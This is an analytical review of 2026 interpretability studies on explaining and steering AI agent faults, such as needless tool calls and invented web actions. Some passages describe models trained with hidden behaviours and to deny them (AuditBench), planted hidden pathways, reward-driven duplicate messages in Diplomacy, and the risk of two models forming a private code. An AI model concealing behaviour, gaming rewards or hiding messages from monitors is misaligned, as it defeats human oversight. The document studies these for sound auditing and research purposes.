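The best predictor of wrong code was a feature in layer 19. It caught 98.5% of the wrong programs, and 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong. Together these give an F1 score of 0.821 (F1 combines the two rates, and 1 is perfect). Tahimic and Cheng call this reliable and suggest using the feature as an alarm. However, the model passed only 29.9% of the problems, so flagging every program would score about

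$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.701 \times 1}{0.701 + 1} \approx 0.824$$

The error predictor's F1 is therefore about the same as that of flagging every program as wrong. Its AUROC of around 0.6 is a fairer measure and indicates a weak signal. The best predictor of correct code had a similar AUROC but an F1 of only 0.504, and Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors better than correctness. However, labelling every program correct would give an F1 of 0.460, so the difference in F1 between the two predictors probably reflects how common wrong programs are.

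The steering experiment used a different feature, in layer 16. Adding it fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 299 of 1,000 programs were correct at the start, adding the feature would fix about 28 programs and break about 44.

Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when the predictor flags a program as likely wrong. At the threshold they report, this would hardly help, because the predictor would flag about 292 of the 299 correct programs along with nearly all the wrong ones. Steering would still break about 43 of the correct ones.

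They also permanently removed the steering direction from everything the model writes to its residual stream. This corrupted 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature with no link to correctness. They conclude the direction is necessary for generating correct code, but it may be needed for writing code of any quality, since the altered model often wrote only comments or empty strings and the feature mainly makes spaces, tabs and comment marks more likely. The control is also a poor match because it came from layer 1.

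The 19.0% shows how much harm removing an irrelevant direction can do. Removing one can also seem to help. When Tahimic and Cheng removed a direction they had linked to wrong code, 2.2% of the wrong programs became correct, compared with 5.5% when they removed the control direction.

### How fragile is steering?

Testing a feature at only one steering strength can give the wrong impression of what it does. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and the basic results held up. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

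Other features were less predictable:

- A tennis feature at strength 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. It took strength 2 to get tennis.
- A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5 and tea at strength 6. At strength 8 the grammar began to break down.
- A feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When the researchers turned it down, the model wrote about a casket instead.

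The right steering strength also differs between features, and some had little effect below 10. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late ones. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words and had different effects when steered.

Ronge and colleagues give examples but don't estimate how often such problems occur. Each example is also a single short output whose wording is partly random, so any small push might have caused the switch from baseball to soccer. A random control would help settle this.

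Anyone steering an agent's features should try a range of strengths, sample many replies at each, and compare the results across the whole range. If the CarMax agent invents actions steadily more often as a "search box" feature's strength rises through the range seen in ordinary runs, that is good evidence of an effect. A jump in invented actions at ten times the usual strength is much weaker evidence.

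### When does a feature explain the fault?

An intervention can produce the expected result through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This shift can be harmless, or it can activate a dormant circuit that happens to produce the expected result.

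Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this by planting hidden pathways in four models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then ran 1,405,500 interventions and switched the pathways off to see which successes depended on them. One popular method searches for whichever direction gives the desired answer when its value is swapped between prompts. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", most of this method's successes went through three of the four kinds of planted pathway (81% to 100%, depending on the model). Checking whether the altered activations looked natural didn't reliably catch these cases.

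The risk seems smaller in models that nobody has tampered with. In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. The figure rose to about 30% on one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen made the search avoid the genuine direction. Their check is unreliable for pathways whose neurons all stay within their natural ranges, so the true figures could be higher. Ablating an SAE feature is probably safer than an optimised search, because nobody has tuned the ablation to give a particular answer.

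A stronger test makes a natural change to the prompt and checks whether the effect passes through the feature. Suppose the CarMax agent invents a search box in 60% of replies, and renaming the "Shop" entry lowers this to 20% and weakens the "search box" feature. The investigator can keep the new name but use activation patching to restore the feature's original strength. If the rate returns to about 60%, the name acts mostly through that feature. If it stays near 20%, the feature may be a by-product, like the one for cryptographic keys, or the name may act through several features at once. Restoring a group of related features would help distinguish these two possibilities.

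## Can features explain a wrong tool call or an invented action?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models giving a single answer to a short prompt. An agent's prompt can run to thousands of tokens, and its typical faults are actions, such as calling a tool it doesn't need, picking the wrong tool, or trying to use something that isn't there. In 2026, several research groups looked inside models for the causes of these faults. They could often predict and change whether a model called a tool, but had much less success explaining invented actions.

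### The web agent that invents page elements

The CarMax example comes from the most direct test, which Aghzal and colleagues published in November 2026. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older open model, on live websites for up to ten steps per task. Of the 2,071 actions in the 300 episodes, 32.6% weren't on the list in the prompt. In these cases, the model most often tried to use a control for searching, finding or exploring that the page didn't have.

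The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the activations of intermediate layers into next-word scores. On steps with invented actions, the scores in layers 21 to 27, the last seven of the model's 28 layers, converged on words such as "Search", "Enter" and "Find". At layer 24, the Chinese word for "search" often came up before the English one. The model therefore seems to have represented the general concept of searching rather than miscopied something on the page.

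They then trained probes to predict whether the model would invent an action. The best probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, had an AUROC of 0.80.

This is no use as an alarm, because the harness can check the action against the list without error. The result matters only because it comes before the model has written even its one-sentence thought.

Probes were more accurate at the start of the selector, the field that identifies the page element. They worked well there even at layer 0, where the model has hardly processed the token, so they may be using a simple cue, such as whether the model has just written "type" or "click".

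Aghzal and colleagues also steered along the probe's direction. The table shows their best setting, layer 17 at the start of the selector.

| Steering strength | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken | Fixed after the list was reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | – |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% | – |

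Steering at strength 40 would reduce the number of invented actions in 1,000 from 326 to about 95. This is a large effect, but an action counts as "fixed" if its replacement is on the list, even if the replacement is useless, and Aghzal and colleagues don't report whether the steered agent completed more tasks. The percentages are consistent with a test on just 41 invented and 129 valid actions, and this was the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, so the fix rate on new pages would probably be lower.

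In the last column, the action list was a numbered list instead of JSON, with the same tasks and selectors. The best fix rate dropped by 27 percentage points. This drop is probably real, but the samples are so small that its true size could be between about 7 and 48 points. The direction evidently depends partly on the prompt's format, so a developer who changed the prompt would have to find the direction again.

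Changing whole components was far less effective. Earlier research had traced some false statements to MLPs outweighing the attention heads, so Aghzal and colleagues tried about 40 combinations of amplifying heads and damping MLPs. The best combination tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones.

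Finally, they applied a public SAE with 131,072 features. They took the ten features whose average activation differed most between invented and valid actions and checked which words each one made more likely. Most of these words were unrelated to the fault.

### Do the reasons hold up?

Aghzal and colleagues argue that existing methods make assumptions that agents violate. Their own data support some of these arguments better than others.

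They say that the computation is spread over many components, so there is no small circuit to find. The 8.9% supports this. Their tests of single components are weaker evidence, because multiplying one MLP's output by ten mostly produced gibberish, which reveals little about how the model normally goes wrong. A spread-out computation can still leave its result in one place, and steering a single direction at a single layer did fix 85% of the cases. So the spread hinders tracing a circuit more than it hinders finding something to steer.

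The cause was also hard to locate in the prompt. The model wrote "Search" with probability 0.33 when noise was added to the action list, compared with 0.67 when noise was added to the task description. The list therefore seems to have encouraged the invented action, which is a little surprising if the agent was simply acting on an expectation about car sites. But the list is much longer than the task description, so the noise disturbed far more of the prompt. The experiment doesn't show which property of the list mattered.

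They also argue that SAEs trained on ordinary text lack features for things that only come up when a model acts, such as keeping track of a goal. Their test can't establish this, though it is plausible. They applied the SAE at the last layer, where features mostly concern the form of the output, even though steering worked best at layer 17. They also ranked features by the raw difference in activation and looked at only ten. In OpenAI's persona study, only one of the ten features that best controlled misalignment made the top ten in the same kind of ranking.

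*Beyond the Black Box* offers some evidence on the other side. It trained probes on public SAE features from GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, read just before each step of multi-step runs. The features carried information about whether the step needed a tool, though probes on raw activations predicted this better. However, the labels came from the dataset, not from the model's later actions, so the probes may have detected only what the task required. The follow-up experiment removed features and reran only the probe, so it shows which features the probe depends on but not whether they affect the model's behavior.

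Researchers can study a single faulty step because its prompt is fixed once the harness has sent it. A plan that forms over several steps is harder to study, because the agent's input changes at every step and edited runs soon diverge from the originals.

Their remaining argument is that there are no matched pairs. Activation patching works best on two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs, whereas an invented action and a valid one usually come from different sites and tasks. Removing the chosen action from the list made the model invent an action only 38% of the time, but the other attempts can be discarded. Dupre la Tour and Mossing needed only 35 pairs for one of their attribution studies, and about 90 attempts would produce that many here. The pairs would be somewhat artificial, since the model invents an action only after its chosen one is removed, but both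 prompts in each pair would have the same page and history.

All of this concerns one small model, one agent design and one type of failure. Aghzal and colleagues think that robots, coding agents and tool-calling agents present the same difficulties, but they base this on other people's research and didn't test it.

### Whether to call a tool at all

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, built matched pairs from long agent prompts. They found that changing one verb in a coding request was often enough to change whether the model called a tool. The model calls a tool when the user asks it to "write" a function, but replies in text when asked to "discuss" the function. They collected 500 pairs for Qwen3-8B and kept only those in which the verb had this effect.

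The model's first output token shows whether it will call a tool, because every tool call opens with the same special marker. In every held-out pair, copying the layer 24 activation at the last prompt token from the "write" prompt to the "discuss" prompt produced a tool call. The average difference between the two activations gave a single direction, the tool-call vector. Adding this vector made the model call a tool on all the held-out "discuss" prompts.

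They then applied the same vector to multi-turn customer-service runs from the benchmark τ²-Bench, with 16 to 43 tools and prompts of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens. Adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into tool calls, and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls. A random vector of the same length changed 0% of the replies and 1.5% of the calls. So a direction found on artificial pairs can also work in real agent runs, though less reliably than on the pairs. Across the seven models they tested, the average of the two rates ranged from 48% to 85%.

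Their explanation of where the vector comes from is more useful for debugging. They removed parts of the prompt and measured the probability of a tool call:

| What the prompt contained besides the request | Neutral request | Request to analyse or discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool descriptions and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| The same without the format template | almost 0 | almost 0 |
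| The same without the tool descriptions | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format template, the text that shows the model how to write a call, makes calling a tool the default whenever there is a task to do. Verbs like "discuss" suppress this default. Gong and colleagues used transcoders to split the MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 into features. The features that were more active on "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between the two sets of prompts as the features more active on "write" prompts, and they mostly wrote against the tool-call direction. Switching off the five strongest suppressing features made the model call a tool on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts.

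This is evidence that those five features matter, but about three-quarters of the replies didn't change, so many other features must also contribute. As with the web agent, the computation is spread out but produces a result compact enough to steer.

Gong and colleagues didn't check whether the calls were appropriate. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Call or Not to Call*, using When2Call, a benchmark in which some requests need a tool and others don't. The six models they tested, from three families, nearly always called a tool when they should have, but were much worse at avoiding unnecessary calls. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, was right on 96% of requests that needed a call and 38% of those that didn't. A typical mistake is calling a music player when the user hasn't named a song.

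Shi and colleagues trained an SAE for each model, first on about 50 million tokens of web text and then on about 10 million tokens of tool-use examples. At the last prompt token, they looked for "call" features, which were more active when the model went on to call a tool, and "no-call" features, which were more active when it asked the user for more information. A probe on five or fewer of these features usually predicted the choice nearly as well as a probe on the raw activations.

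They then defined a margin $m$, the average activation of the call features minus the average activation of the no-call features, and fitted

$$\Pr(\text{call}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta m + \beta_0)}}$$

If tool calls depended only on the balance between the two groups, $\beta_0$ would be zero and the model would call a tool half the time when the groups were equally active ($m = 0$). For Qwen3.5-4B, the fit gives $\beta \approx 4.0$ and $\beta_0 \approx 2.1$, so the model calls a tool 89% of the time at $m = 0$. The odds are even when the no-call features are ahead by 0.53 ($m = -0.53$). This even point was negative in all six models. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models have a built-in bias towards calling that doesn't depend on how active the features are.

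That conclusion seems too strong. The two groups contain different features with their own typical strengths, so equal averages need not mean equal evidence. The intercept also depends on how often the model calls a tool. In the data collected to find features, Qwen3.5-4B made 2,163 calls and asked for information 751 times. With those counts, a margin that carried no information would give $\beta_0 = \ln(2163/751) \approx 1.06$, or a 74% probability of a call at $m = 0$. Some of the measured bias may therefore just reflect that the model calls tools too often. The result held up in 34 of 36 tests with other SAEs, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't answer either objection.

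Correcting the bias is a better test. Shi and colleagues steered each model by $-\beta_0/\beta$, which should exactly cancel the offset. For comparison, they also added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to ask first if the request lacked necessary details.

| Model | Right when a call is needed | Right when no call is needed | Overall | Overall with the added sentence instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
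| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0 → 91.8% | 37.8 → 51.1% | 69.8 → 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5 → 91.7% | 37.6 → 54.6% | 69.9 → 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 91.7 → 86.7% | 34.7 → 45.9% | 66.0 → 68.3% | 66.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 92.0 → 89.9% | 41.7 → 45.8% | 69.3 → 70.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.2 → 99.2% | 5.6 → 5.6% | 57.1 → 57.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 98.6 → 89.8% | 2.3 → 9.4% | 55.2 → 53.6% | 59.2% |

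Steering helped the Qwen models and the smaller Ministral most. It did nothing for one Gemma model and made the other worse. Shi and colleagues attribute this to features that barely separate right calls from wrong ones in those two models. In the best case, Qwen3.5-9B, cancelling the offset removed only about a quarter of the errors on requests that needed no call. Either the offset is a small part of the problem or the steering didn't fully cancel it.

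The added sentence would be easy for a developer to try, but it was a less selective fix, reducing Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on requests that needed a tool call from 96% to 68%.

The correction also improved results on 100 requests from a second benchmark, ACEBench, using the same features and directions. It raised the four non-Gemma models' overall score from 78.0% to 83.8%. An ordinary steering vector, made without an SAE, raised it to 82.8%. All of these tests were single-turn, so they don't show how the correction would affect a long run.

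The two studies may be describing the same default. If the format template also makes calling a tool the default in Shi and colleagues' models, the offset comes from the prompt and isn't built into the model's decision rule. Neither group tested this. Gong and colleagues report the results of removing parts of the prompt for Qwen3-8B, which isn't one of Shi and colleagues' six models. A developer whose agent calls tools needlessly could test whether the template is the cause just by rewording it and resampling.

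### Which tool does the model choose?

The choice between tools can also be read from activations, but it is easy to confuse with the topic of the request. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged the activations from two or three example requests per tool to get a vector for each one. They predicted the tool for a new request by picking the closest vector, and switched from one tool to another by adding the difference between the two vectors. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, adding the difference changed the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs from a list of 15 made-up tools. On real APIs with newly worded requests, it worked 31% to 53% of the time.

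The last-layer results are less impressive than they sound, because steering there can only affect the first token of the tool's name. It never switched a call from `get_weather` to `get_news`, since both start with "get", and forcing the first token worked at least as well. In the middle layers of the three models that Wu and colleagues examined closely, however, the tool direction switched more calls than a direction that only raised the score of the tool's name. This suggests that the model makes part of the choice before it starts preparing to write the name.

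Their vectors can also help flag wrong calls. The model was more likely to choose the wrong tool when a request was about equally close to two tools. This signal predicted wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 in three models.

But a small text encoder given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the vectors did. Wu and colleagues separated the model's choice from the topic by shuffling the tool list, which sometimes changed the model's answer while the request stayed the same. In those cases, a method that reads only the topic can match each answer to its list order no better than chance. Gemma 3 4B's activations pointed to the answer given under the current order 172 times and to the other answer 75 times, so they did reflect its choice. For Qwen 3 4B the count was 76 each. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 92 to 80, which didn't pass the test the researchers had set in advance.

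They also tried the vectors in a working agent. On 20 live airline tasks, they replaced the tool the model chose with the one its activations pointed to. The success rate changed by −30 to +5 percentage points, depending on the model, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) raised a model's rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points by steering one feature. They compared Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning for tool use, using a crosscoder, which here is a dictionary of features trained on both versions at once. They reserved part of the dictionary for features found only in the version after reinforcement learning. The steered feature came from that part and responds to the formatting of tool calls.

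However, in their worked example, the prompt lists seven tools for handling lists and text but apparently contains no user request. The unsteered model responds with a request for clarification, which gets no credit. The steered model generates a made-up user request to split a list of numbers into chunks, then calls the right tool for it. The scoring counts this as correct because the call has the right format and names a tool on the list. Someone debugging an agent would consider it an error, the same kind of needless call that Shi and colleagues were trying to prevent.

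Shportko and colleagues say they measured a tendency to produce tool calls rather than a new ability. The 65 points come from 40 prompts, with a 95% interval of 48 to 82, and they didn't retest the best setting on new prompts.

### Reading thousands of runs at once

Features can also help an investigator decide what to look for when there are too many logs to read. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two attempts to train Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. One attempt improved the model's play and the other stalled. Together they produced transcripts from 6,400 games, each about 50,000 tokens long.

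Yan and colleagues ran the agent's transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and recorded which of the roughly 262,000 features in a public SAE were active. The features therefore served as searchable tags for the text, and they can't reveal anything about the agent that the transcripts don't contain. But the method works on any agent whose logs are available, even if its weights are not.

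They looked for features whose activation on the agent's own output rose or fell during training. A language model labelled these features, discarded the uninteresting ones and grouped the rest into hypotheses, such as that the agent, which was playing France, increasingly adopts a Napoleonic persona. For comparison, other language models summarised the transcripts in stages and proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

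Yan and colleagues tested the hypotheses in three ways. Three experts who had worked on the training environment rated how helpful each hypothesis was. Language-model judges guessed which of two short passages came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis as a hint. Volunteers then did the same task.

| Source of the hypotheses | Rated helpful by experts | Helped model judges | Helped volunteers |
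|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model summaries | 90% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Single SAE features | 63% | 9 of 20 | not tested |
| Grouped SAE features | 85% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |

The experts liked the summaries best, but most hypotheses from the summaries, and several from SAE features, made the volunteers less accurate. A hint about diplomacy in foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because some of the passages contained no such diplomacy.

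However, the guessing task favours features. Each passage was only 250 tokens long, which is enough to show a royal title but not a betrayal planned over several turns. One passage in each pair given to the model judges also came from a place where the hypothesis applied. The volunteers' results are rough too, because 32 people gave 277 answers, perhaps eight per hypothesis with the hint.

Yan and colleagues tested ten of the grouped hypotheses by adding them to the instructions of an untrained model. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, or 14.2%. They report $t = 2.91$ and $p = 0.006$, which fit 20 games with the hypotheses and 20 without, but they describe ten of each, which would give $t$ of about 2.1 and $p$ of about 0.06. They also didn't try ten hypotheses from the summaries, or general advice about Diplomacy, so we can't tell whether the features were responsible for the gain.

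The case studies are more convincing as examples of debugging. One feature changed sharply in the successful attempt but stayed flat in the stalled one. It tracked correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game, a tool the stalled model never learned to use properly. The difference showed up at training step 6, three steps before the rewards diverged.

Other features showed that the successful agent had started sending duplicate messages and writing duplicate diary entries. The reward function gave a small bonus for the messages but nothing for the diary entries. A text search confirmed both behaviors. Counting tool calls and repeated messages would have exposed all of this without an SAE, but only if someone had thought to count them.

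### What separates the successes from the failures?

Part of the difference is what each group counts as success. Wu and colleagues count a switched tool name, and Shportko and colleagues count a well-formed call. By that standard, the web-agent study also succeeded, since steering fixed 85% of the invented actions. Aghzal and colleagues call the result partial because steering didn't explain why the agent invents actions, which is what they wanted to know. Among the studies of tool choice, only the work on whether to call a tool gets far in explaining the agent's behavior. Even there, researchers found the cause that a developer could most easily act on, the format template, by editing the prompt.

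The decision to call a tool is also easier to attribute to features than an invented web action is, because it comes down to one token at a known position, which researchers can measure exactly. An invented action takes dozens of tokens. "Invented" describes a mismatch between the whole action and the list, not any single token, and the harness can compute that mismatch but the model may not represent it. An imaginary search box, a miscopied selector and a button from the previous page would all count as inventions, but they may have little in common inside the model. Averaging over them could easily hide a feature that explains one kind well.

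Nobody has yet shown that steering a feature helps an agent complete more tasks. The closest attempts are the live airline test, which used tool vectors and found no clear gain, and the Diplomacy games, where the hypotheses were added to the prompt rather than used for steering.

A better test of the CarMax failure would use methods from the studies that worked. The investigator would collect only the steps where the model invents a search box, and for each one look for a small change to the action list that makes the model choose a listed action instead. The two versions of the prompt should have the same number of tokens so that their activations line up. Where the change works, the output to explain is the first token that differs between the two replies. The investigator could then rank SAE features from the middle layers by their attribution to that token, preferably using an SAE trained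 on data that includes web pages and action lists.

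## Are sparse-autoencoder features the right thing to inspect?

The test proposed for the CarMax failure uses SAE features, but an investigator could instead train a probe on the same activations, have another model describe the activations in words, or examine the network's own neurons. Enthusiasm for SAEs has cooled since 2024, and the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have changed their priorities. Researchers disagree about how accurately SAEs represent what is inside a model and whether they help anyone find anything.

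### What the dictionary loses and rearranges

An SAE's reconstruction omits part of the activation, up to 35% of the variance in the case of Claude 3 Sonnet. This can spoil an experiment. To remove a feature, an investigator might set it to zero and give the model the SAE's new reconstruction in place of the original activation. But this also removes everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and either loss could change the output. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, give an edit that avoids the problem:

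$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $D$ is the decoder, and $z$ and $z'$ are the feature strengths before and after the edit. In the two-number example from the first section, the activation was (3, 1.5), the baseline was (1, 1), and "search" had a strength of 1.8. Removing "search" the careless way gives (1, 1). The formula gives (1.2, 1.5), which correctly keeps the second number at 1.5 because "search" affects only the first.

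SAEs also don't divide up concepts the way a person would. One problem is splitting, where several features share one concept. Suppose an SAE has five features for different kinds of search box, and each failing step activates only one of them. The "search box" attribution of 2.0 in the earlier example would then average 0.4 per feature over many failures, no higher than the irrelevant "car listings" feature.

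Another problem is absorption, where a general feature doesn't activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specialised feature represents them instead. The feature that responds to words beginning with "sta" but not to "state" is probably an example. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "begins with sta" and "is the word state" are directions at right angles, each present at strength 1 when the word is "state". Two separate features would add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation at a strength of √2, so it adds only about 1.41. Training therefore favours the merged feature, and the general one doesn't activate on "state". A general feature for "not on the list" could likewise be inactive on search boxes, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't detected the problem.

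The features an SAE finds also depend on its settings. Researchers can measure this only on artificial data, where they know the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report one such experiment with 128 true features. An SAE that kept the 20 strongest features on each input recovered 98.4% of the true features, while one that kept 50 recovered 23.4%. Another method recovered all of them when its assumptions about how often features occur were right, and 3.9% when they were wrong. We can infer little from these figures about how much a real SAE misses, but nobody knows the right settings for a real model.

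The random seed can also affect which features an SAE finds, because different sets of features may reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that even when a feature recurs with another seed, that doesn't validate its meaning. High interpretability scores aren't much reassurance either, because in several settings SAEs trained on models with randomised weights scored about as well as SAEs trained on real ones. The randomised models haven't learned anything, so the scores must partly reflect structure that exists without training.

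### When the property is already known

If an investigator knows what to look for, a simpler method usually does at least as well as an SAE. In earlier examples, raw activations predicted GPT-2's failures as well as 100 SAE features did, and were slightly better at predicting whether a model would call a tool.

Published comparisons don't all agree, partly because they use different baselines. Some favourable results for SAEs came from comparing them with a classifier that read only the last token's activation. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) added classifiers that combine raw activations from many tokens, using a learned weighting of the tokens. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this reduced the apparent advantage of SAE probes that also combine tokens. The choice of baseline matters for agents because the relevant evidence may appear thousands of tokens before the end of their prompts.

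Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that probes built on a few interpretable features mostly did not hold up better on unfamiliar data, although the team had hoped for at least that advantage.

SAEs can also be worse for steering. In a benchmark that steers Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language, steering with the average difference between raw activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of whether the answer is relevant and in the right language. The same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The raw method did best at layer 20 and the SAE method at layer 25, but the two didn't have the same layers available, so the gap could reflect the layer as well as the SAE. This may not matter much to a developer, because a steering vector can come from any layer, while SAE features are limited to layers that have a public SAE.

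### Finding what nobody thought to look for

The main defence of SAEs is that somebody has to name a property before they can train a probe for it. The harness can label every invented action by checking the list, so training a probe to predict them is easy, but the probe won't explain why the model invents them. An investigator could train another probe for "expects a search box" only after thinking of that explanation and collecting examples of it. An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, so a feature nobody expected may turn up near the top of a ranking.

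Nanda makes a similar distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the DeepMind team's work. SAEs were "pretty great" at suggesting explanations for unfamiliar behaviour, but performed worse than probes and steering vectors when the concept was known.

Several results support the first half of this:

- SAEs revealed that models have separate representations for people and things they know facts about and those they don't.
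- They helped researchers discover a goal that others had deliberately trained into a model and hidden.
- OpenAI's two studies found the "toxic persona" and "provocative" features without anyone naming them beforehand.

These are all successes that researchers chose to publish. They don't show how often an SAE leads to a plausible but wrong explanation, as with the cryptographic-keys feature in GPT-2, or whether an investigator with simpler tools would have missed the right one. To find that out, somebody has to give different tools to equally skilled investigators and count how often they succeed with each tool.

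### Do features help an investigator?

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, hard-coding the answers to software tests, or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

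The agent could always chat with the model. Some versions also had a tool for reading or changing activations, and others had a tool that uses only text. The best text tools were "scaffolded", meaning a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all, and returned the answers. Text completion means the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format, and prefilling means someone else writes the opening words of its answer.

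| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all models | Success on one model that opposes AI regulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 1 of 16 |
| SAE features | little improvement | 8 of 16 |
| Activation oracle | better on 8 of 14 behaviours | 14 of 16 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | 15 of 16 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | 15 of 16 |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It was one of the two best tools for working with internals, but the scaffolded text tools did better overall.

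The last column is the best published case for SAEs in this benchmark. The SAE helped as intended, by showing features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until it found the bias. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case to illustrate a success, and the model was one of 12 they had used while developing their tools, so the result might be weaker on a new model. Both scaffolded tools in the table also found the behaviour nearly every time without looking inside the model.

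The agent didn't always guess correctly, even when the evidence was good. On a model that hard-codes test answers, the SAE features included ones for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found it with text tools too. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same features.

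The advantage of the text tools also depends on how the model learned its hidden behaviour. Half of the models learned it from documents describing it, and raw text completion can get such a model to write similar text. On these models, scaffolded text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time. The other half learned it from example conversations. Among those that also had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A web agent that invents search boxes probably didn't learn to do so from documents describing that bug, so the 58% may be a poor guide to how well text tools would work on it.

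AuditBench also tests a different task from debugging. The investigator had to discover what was odd about a model, and the SAE tool used activations from 50 generic prompts. A developer with a failing step already knows the symptom and can inspect the activations leading up to it, which should make the features more relevant. But the developer can also edit and resample that step, so the text-only alternative is stronger too.

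### Describing activations in words

An investigator with a list of features still has to work out what they mean in combination. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes the whole activation in text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and generates a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone.

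If $h$ is the activation and $z$ is a description that the verbaliser ($AV$) writes, training tries to minimise the average squared error of the reconstructor ($AR$):

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\big[\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2\,\big]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to better reconstructions. The reconstructor receives only the description, so a good description has to carry information about the activation.

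This doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the description, since the two models could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

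The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. As with an SAE, the cause of a fault could be in the unexplained variance.

NLAs have led researchers to some good explanations. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned the idea that the user was really a native speaker of that language, well before the model started writing in it. In one case this idea appeared before the prompt mentioned vodka, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

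In the case where the tool returned 492, NLA descriptions also suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and the attribution graph then supported this.

The researchers also use the descriptions for experiments. They edit a description, have the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into activations, and steer the model with the difference. In one test, Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". Changing the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse changed the rhyme about half the time. For the CarMax agent, an investigator could change "expects a search field" to "expects a list of links" and count how often the agent still invents a search box.

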